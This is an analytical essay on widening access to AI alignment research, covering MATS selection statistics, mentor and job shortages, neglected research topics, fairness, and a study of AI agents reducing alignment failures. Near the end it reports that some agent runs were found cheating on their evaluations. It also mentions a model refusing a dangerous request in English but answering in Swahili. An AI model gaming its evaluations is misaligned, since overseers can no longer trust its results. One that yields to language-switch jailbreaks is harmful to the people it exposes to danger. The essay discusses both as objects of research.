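Stipends, visa support and shared tests cost money, so a funder will want to know what the field gains when more people can compete. Critics of unequal access tend to make three claims together: the field loses able researchers, neglects important questions, and treats the people it shuts out unfairly. Any of these could be true without the others. An unfair process might do little harm to the research, and a field that hired the most able people could still overlook something important.

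### What a larger pool would add

MATS received about 2,200 applications for some 120 places in summer 2026. Suppose that research ability among the applicants follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that MATS could measure it perfectly and admit the top 120. In standard deviations above the average applicant, the fellows' average ability would be

φ(z) / p

Here p is the share of applicants MATS admits, z is the cutoff that only this share exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff. If MATS admits 120 of 2,200 applicants, p is 0.0545, z is 1.60 and the average is 2.03. If better access brought in another 2,200 applicants of equal ability, z would rise to 1.92 and the average to 2.30, a gain of 0.28 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

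Real selection is much less accurate. MATS's application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. That correlation halves both the fellows' advantage over the average applicant and the gain from doubling the pool, which falls to 0.14. The average fellow would move from about the 84th percentile of applicants to about the 88th. The correlation may be higher among all applicants than among the few who got in, so the true gain could lie between 0.14 and 0.28.

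Doubling the pool is also a generous assumption. If barriers keep out one equally able person for every four who apply, removing them would add about 0.09 with perfect selection and 0.05 with a correlation of 0.5.

The newcomers might be less skilled when they apply, because many of them would have missed the teaching and unpaid projects that current applicants had. If they scored half a standard deviation lower on average, they would win about 28 of the 120 places, and the gain under perfect selection would be 0.10 instead of 0.28. To get the rest of the gain, a program would have to train people before testing them.

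The number of places matters as much as the number of applicants:

| Places | Applicants | Fellows' average ability, perfect selection | Fellows' average ability, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2,200 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 120 | 4,400 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 240 | 2,200 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| 240 | 4,400 | 2.03 | 1.01 |

If MATS doubled its places without attracting more applicants, its fellows would be less able on average. If it also had twice as many applicants, it could keep the same standard. Wider access therefore helps a growing field more than one with a fixed number of jobs.

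Looking only at averages also misses the few people who might matter most. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, so 2,200 applicants would include three such people and 4,400 would include six. At a correlation of 0.5, MATS would miss many of them, admitting about 1.5 on average from the smaller pool and 2.2 from the larger one. That is over 40% more, although the average fellow would hardly change. If each of these exceptional people did as much useful research as ten ordinary fellows, the larger pool would be worth about six extra ordinary fellows per cohort.

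Nobody has measured how unevenly the value of alignment research is spread, and a bell curve may describe the extremes badly. On these figures, though, the talent argument is modest for the typical place and stronger for rare individuals. It also covers only people old and skilled enough to apply, so it leaves out talent lost in childhood.

### Mentors, managers and jobs

The field may already have enough applicants. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organizations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. That shortage makes hiring extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out.

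A researcher who can spare five hours a week for supervision and gives each fellow one hour can supervise five fellows, whether 200 or 400 people apply. Reading the extra 200 applications also takes some of that researcher's time.

Jobs are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post, projects that research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. The 2025 count of the field found roughly 600 full-time technical positions. The figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of work, but if the number of technical jobs doubled in a year, three or four new fellows would still compete for each added job.

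The same post reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If places stay empty because too few applicants are good enough, a larger pool would fill them, and assuming a fixed number of places understates what wider access could add. But more applicants would not help much if places stay empty because mentors are very choosy, or because the program can't tell which of the remaining applicants are good.

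An older set of MATS interviews, with 31 people in early 2024, shows what kinds of researchers employers wanted. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from each one, "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and "Amplifiers" understand the research but are best at managing people and projects. AI companies and very small organizations mostly wanted Iterators, while organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few organizations wanted more Connectors, although many inexperienced ones were applying to MATS and similar programs.

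These preferences are more than two years old, and the interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. The preferences still matter for access because each role has different barriers. According to yams and colleagues, management skills are common outside the field, and organizations often hire managers who have had little exposure to AI safety. A 45-year-old who has run a software team could therefore be useful quickly. But she is unlikely to apply for a fellowship designed for 25-year-olds, and if she has children or needs a visa, a room in Berkeley for twelve weeks won't provide childcare or permission to work.

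Connectors depend heavily on contacts because they improve by debating their ideas with many experienced researchers. These researchers have little time and often work in communities that are hard to enter. Most interviewees thought that recognizing a good connector takes extended conversations over several weeks. Someone in Nairobi with original ideas and no acquaintances in the field would struggle to get even one such conversation.

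Unequal access contributes to the shortage of mentors. A good researcher who could not afford to enter the field in 2021 is not there to supervise anyone in 2026, and visa rules can keep out experienced scientists as easily as students. The shortage favors helping experienced people move in from other fields, where they could become mentors or managers within a year or two, over attracting thousands more beginners to the same fellowships.

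Another response is to pay for research that needs no mentor. *Industrializing a small field*, a forum post from August 2026, points to a proposal by Boyd Kane, who argues that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because mentoring does not scale. Kane suggests research bounties, payments for solving a stated problem. A stranger without a degree, a referee or a visa can win one, but is paid only after doing the work. If a $10,000 bounty takes 250 hours and a contestant has a 20% chance of winning, she earns $8 an hour on average and will probably earn nothing. People with savings can take that risk more easily, though sponsors could reduce it by also paying for promising early results.

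### Short timelines and people who are ready now

Many people in the field expect very powerful AI within a few years. If they are right, a researcher who can start today may be more useful than a better one who needs years of training. Even without that deadline, MATS has reason to prefer candidates who need little training, because its research phase is short (ten weeks in 2024). yams and colleagues wrote that choosing applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training a fast learner from scratch.

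Suppose Carl, the history graduate, needs two years of training and would then do 30% more useful research each year than a candidate who is ready now. If research can still affect the outcome for T years, Carl would contribute 1.3 × (T − 2) years' worth of work and the other candidate would contribute T. Carl would contribute more only if T is greater than about 8.7. With five years left, he would contribute 3.9 years' worth and the other candidate 5.

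The result changes if a funder is unsure how much time is left. If five years and twenty years are equally likely, Carl's expected contribution is 13.7 years' worth and the ready candidate's is 12.5, because Carl gains so much in the longer case. A funder can therefore think training him is worthwhile without being confident that powerful AI is far away. These calculations leave out the time teachers would spend on Carl and the chance that he gives up.

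Short timelines make some barriers more urgent to remove. Wanjiku, the computer science graduate in Nairobi, already has most of the skills she needs. If her work can be useful only for the next five years and a visa delays her by 18 months, she loses 30% of her potential contribution. Short timelines are a reason to pay for immigration lawyers, remote jobs and emergency living costs, and to spend less on camps for sixteen-year-olds, but not a reason to oppose all spending on access.

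*Industrializing a small field* draws the opposite lesson from the same deadline. It argues that AI safety must quickly turn from a community into an industry and offers the Manhattan Project as a model. A field that grew that fast could not rely on people its leaders already knew. It would also need many more managers and supervisors than it has, so it would soon run into the shortage that MATS describes.

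### Which questions researchers overlook

Researchers' backgrounds can affect which problems they notice. An engineer who speaks Swahili might find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, while a team of English speakers might never test that language. If the field hires from a narrow group, it could miss whole classes of such failures. The example is plausible, but showing a general pattern requires evidence on who researchers are and what they study.

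*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second pass removed papers that raised safety or ethics only as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also checked how the remaining papers treated race.

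Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a real focus on race. Three ethics conferences published 55% of them, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

The definitions produced part of this result. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the wording of the abstracts, regardless of the model's classification. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety. But a researcher can study a harm well and call it bias, so the wording is better evidence of how two fields divide their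 work than of whether anyone does it.

The labels are fairly reliable on race, since a second language model's labels nearly always matched on which papers named Black communities. The labels matched less often on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper, so the totals for each field are less certain. The models labeled papers from titles and abstracts alone, so they would have missed papers that discuss race only in the main text.

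Silva and Oduro attribute the neglect to the values underlying AI safety. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one group of people as if it stood for all of humanity. On this view, the usual definition of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

Another finding from the study weakens that explanation. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. These are among the subjects that people in AI safety say they worry about most, so the number of conference papers on a subject is a poor guide to how much the field cares about it. Researchers may favor topics that are easy to measure and publish, and much alignment work appears on forums and company websites that the study did not include.

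Problems can still go unnoticed when the two fields don't read each other's work. Silva and Oduro cite papers which found that methods for reducing toxic language, and some alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English. Suppose a company trains a model to avoid abuse, and the model starts refusing harmless messages in that dialect. The training has failed by the company's own standards, but a safety team that leaves the subject to ethics researchers might not find out.

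Researchers' training seems to affect which methods they value. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Survey participants rated how useful different methods would be for studying each of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions. Some methods involved people, such as interviews or user trials, and others relied on models and benchmarks.

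Technical researchers had a weaker preference for methods involving people than social scientists and others in related disciplines did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The survey's estimates imply that technical researchers still rated these methods above the alternatives, by about 0.4 points for serious harms that are already happening but only 0.1 points for serious harms in the future.

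Respondents named lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another needed $300,000 for an experiment on how people work with AI and could not run it after losing a grant. If costs differ that much, newcomers of any background have a strong reason to choose computational projects.

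Neither study links researchers' backgrounds to the topics they choose. Silva and Oduro did not examine who wrote the papers. Bo and colleagues asked about discipline, education, employer and country, but not about class, race or gender. They recruited mostly through one conference, and 91% of respondents worked in North America or Europe.

The closest thing to evidence of a link is one interview, in which a woman in a highly theoretical group said she avoided studies with human participants because colleagues might think she was there only as a woman doing "'woman' research". Her gender affected her choice of methods by pushing her toward what her colleagues were already doing. If this is common, hiring people from more varied backgrounds will do little to widen the range of research questions as long as supervisors and reviewers reward the usual ones.

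A program could find out more easily by asking applicants which question they would most like to study before showing them its mentors' projects. If the answers varied by background but the fellows' later work didn't, the program would know that its choice of projects was narrowing the research. Until someone collects such data, the claim that unequal access causes questions to be neglected is reasonable but unproven.

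### Fairness and results

A way of selecting researchers can be unfair even if it doesn't weaken the research. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. By that standard, it is unfair for an applicant to lose a place to an equally able and hard-working rival because only the rival's parents could pay the rent.

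*Where is the Social Justice in EA?*, a forum essay about effective altruism in general, applies a similar idea to the movement's belief in merit. Its author, a white Canadian woman, writes that degrees and good jobs depend on where a person was born and that bright girls in Malawi would achieve the same with the same advantages. She concludes that selection "is not based on merit, but privilege". This goes too far for alignment research, since an applicant with a good paper usually has real skill. But people can deserve credit for how they used their opportunities even if they did nothing to deserve those opportunities.

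Alignment jobs also carry some power, because the people who design safety tests influence which models a company releases to millions of users. Public money pays for some of these jobs. UK citizens have a stronger claim to a fair chance at a post at the UK's AI Security Institute, which their taxes fund, than at a job with a privately funded research group.

The usual reply is that alignment research exists to protect everyone, and it could protect far more people than apply to do it. If a less fair process produced safer AI, even the candidates it rejected would benefit. One commenter on the essay argued similarly that privileged people join effective altruism to use their advantages for others, so critics should look at whether they work on the right problems. Many rejected candidates also have good alternatives. Being turned away from MATS is a much smaller injustice than being unable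 to attend school, because a rejected software engineer usually keeps a well-paid job.

This is a good reason not to sacrifice much safety for fairer hiring. It doesn't justify every unfair practice, because someone still has to show that the practice improves the research, and the results of MATS's coding test gave little evidence that it did. When selectors can't tell which of two applicants is better, preferring the one who had fewer advantages would be fairer and probably wouldn't harm the research.

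Fairness and results can still conflict. If graduates of famous universities perform slightly better on average, a program that ignores the university's name may choose slightly weaker fellows, while one that uses it will penalize able people for a choice they made at 17. Someone who cares only about results will use the name, but someone who cares about fairness may accept a small loss in performance to avoid using it. Better data could show how large the loss is, but how much of it to accept depends on how much one values fairness.

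### What automated research may change

All of this assumes that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on some of the work that new alignment researchers often do. Chen, the lead author, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce ten known failures in small open models, such as deception or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, check the score and try again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers discarded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

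For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues say. The agents could learn from their mistakes, and their result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, while people submitted about four ideas per failure. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random error would make the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. Random error can't fully explain the agents' result, because for every failure the top method also beat the untrained model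 on a test the agents had not used.

Averages can overstate the gap between the agents and human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The company treats the experiment mainly as evidence for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

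Still, agents cost much less than human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the human ideas made no clear difference.

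Cheap agents could let more people do alignment research. Anthropic has published the software, and the experiments on small models need little equipment. The 27-year-old engineer could do in one night work that might have taken her months of evenings, and Carl could test an idea before he learned to write all the code. People would still have to decide which failures to measure. Someone who knows how a model mistreats Swahili speakers could build a test for it and have agents look for a remedy. Knowledge that few current researchers have might therefore become more valuable.

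But the agents are good at the work junior researchers are usually paid to do. Trying many variations of a known method and keeping the best is close to the job of the Iterator, the type of researcher employers wanted most in 2024. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that automation was raising the bar for people entering the field. If organizations hire fewer beginners, newcomers will lose the paid work in which they learn to judge research, which is the skill employers will want from them. People who can learn it from a parent, a professor or a friend in the field would then have a larger advantage.

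AI agents may also make it harder for applicants to prove their ability. A public project has been one of the few ways for a stranger to impress a selector. If an agent can produce a similar project overnight, selectors learn less about the applicant from it and may rely more on references and famous universities. Supervised tests or interviews about the project could limit this effect, but they take up staff time.

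The experiment covered only failures that existing tests can measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to open-ended problems where people struggle to judge an answer. No one appears to have measured whether AI agents have changed the number of junior alignment jobs or the kinds of people who get them.

Much may depend on who checks the agents' work. The agents in the experiment wrote 1,601 short papers, and another AI system found cheating in 39 of the runs. A person who spent 15 minutes on each paper would need 400 hours to read them all. Organizations could pay newcomers to do some of that checking and learn from it. If only senior researchers did it, it would take up scarce time that they could spend supervising fellows.
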